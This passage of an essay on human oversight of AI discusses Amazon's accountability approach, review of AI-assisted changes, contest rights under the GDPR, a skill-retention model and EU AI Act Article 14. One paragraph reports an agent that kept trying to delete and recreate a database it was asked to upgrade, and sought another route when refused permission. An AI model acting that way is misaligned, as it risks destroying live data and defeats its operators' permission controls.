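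Amazon's alternative, "accountability end to end," makes whoever deploys an agent responsible for what it does. Each agent has its own identity, and the logs record on whose behalf it acted. Amazon also forbids certain destructive actions, caps each agent's privileges and narrows them for each task.

Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, points out that Amazon sells AI agents and that customers can run many more of them without human checkpoints. Hembree adds that this does not make Brandwine wrong. The more serious weakness is that Brandwine offers an analogy but no measurements of how quickly reviewers get worse.

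After a series of outages, Amazon also added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that it happened because an engineer followed advice an AI agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A senior engineer might have known that the wiki was outdated, which is the kind of private information that justifies review, although updating the wiki would also have helped.

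Holding someone responsible afterwards also does little good when an action is irreversible. Brandwine described an agent that was asked to upgrade a database and kept trying to delete and recreate it. When told that it lacked permission, it looked for another way. Explaining that the deletion would disrupt live systems worked much better, but he did not claim that any of Amazon's safeguards is foolproof. A company could therefore drop routine approvals and still require a person to approve any deletion of live data. Such requests are rare, and a large share are probably mistakes, so the reviewer has good reason to pay attention.

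### Reasons that do not depend on information

A company may want people involved even if its audit shows that they add no information. Its reason for involving them then determines what it needs from them.

Accountability requires someone with the power to change how the AI is used. An adviser who has four minutes per draft and no say over the workload can take the blame for an error but could have done little to prevent it. Naito cites the scholar Madeleine Clare Elish's term for such a person, a "moral crumple zone." The partner who chose the AI and set the workload is a better person to hold responsible, and can accept that responsibility without reading each draft.

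People affected by a decision may have a right to contest it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, gives people this right for certain important decisions made entirely by automated means, along with the right to have a person intervene and to give their own point of view. The reviewer has to hear the objection, look at the evidence again and be free to change the result. This can bring in private information, because the person affected often knows something the system does not. It also limits review to the decisions people contest. But some people never object, such as those who do not respond when a company sues them over a debt. Courts check default judgments partly to protect them, so a right to contest cannot replace routine review everywhere.

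Someone has to notice that a system has started to fail before it can be stopped, and a person who approves outputs one at a time may struggle to notice. In the study of heart sounds, few of the physicians mentioned without prompting that their AI had got worse. Someone who tracks the error rate in a weekly random sample is more likely to notice the failure, but they also need the authority and technical means to halt the system.

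Skill is a reason to keep people working, though not necessarily reviewing. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models how much work people must do themselves to remain able to take over from an AI. Let π be the AI's failure rate, φ the rate at which people learn from handling failures, and γ the rate at which unused skill fades. People keep their skill if the share of work in which they are actively engaged is at least

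h = γ / (φπ + γ).

If γ is a tenth of φ, this share is 50% when the AI fails 10% of the time and 91% when it fails 1% of the time, so people have to do more work without relying on the AI as it becomes more reliable.

This assumes that people learn only from the AI's failures. The paper notes that the paradox survives even if people also learn from checking correct outputs, unless they learn as much from this as from diagnosing a failure. But the paradox can become too small to matter. If people learn half as much from checking a correct output, the required share rises only from 15% to 17% in the same example. The size of the paradox therefore depends on how much people learn from checking, and someone who clicks "approve" after a glance presumably learns very little. Setting aside some questions for advisers to answer without the AI would preserve their skill more reliably, and would show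 the firm how good they still are.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act limits an organisation's choice by requiring human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage, and AI in products such as medical devices. An AI that drafts tax answers probably falls outside this category.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text in force on 27 July 2026, people must be able to oversee such systems effectively while they are in use. As appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

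- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on AI outputs
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it in any particular situation
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure.

The article requires a person to approve every output only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

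These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act to postpone them, partly because technical standards were late. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also expects the Act's main milestones to be complete by the second date. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14, but it softened a separate duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure their staff's AI literacy and now have to support its development.

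In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green concluded from the available evidence that people mostly cannot. The policies then do harm by making faulty algorithms seem safe and by letting agencies and vendors shift the blame to the human overseers.

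Much of Green's criticism applies to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, although it predates the Act's adoption. Under the article, a hospital must enable its doctors to override a triage system, but there is no standard for how often those overrides should be right. The article also calls for doctors to be aware of over-reliance, although awareness alone may not prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the Act's focus on the companies that supply AI neglects causes of over-reliance in the system's design and the setting where people use it. For example, a supplier cannot control how many patients each doctor sees.

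Green's conclusion about people's abilities is too general, since a few bail judges seem to have improved on their algorithm, and the law students caught most of their assistant's mistakes. But Green's remedy allows for such exceptions. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the agency's justification and evidence. The agency could get the evidence about oversight from an audit like the accounting firm's, if it ran the audit in a trial before the algorithm affected anyone.
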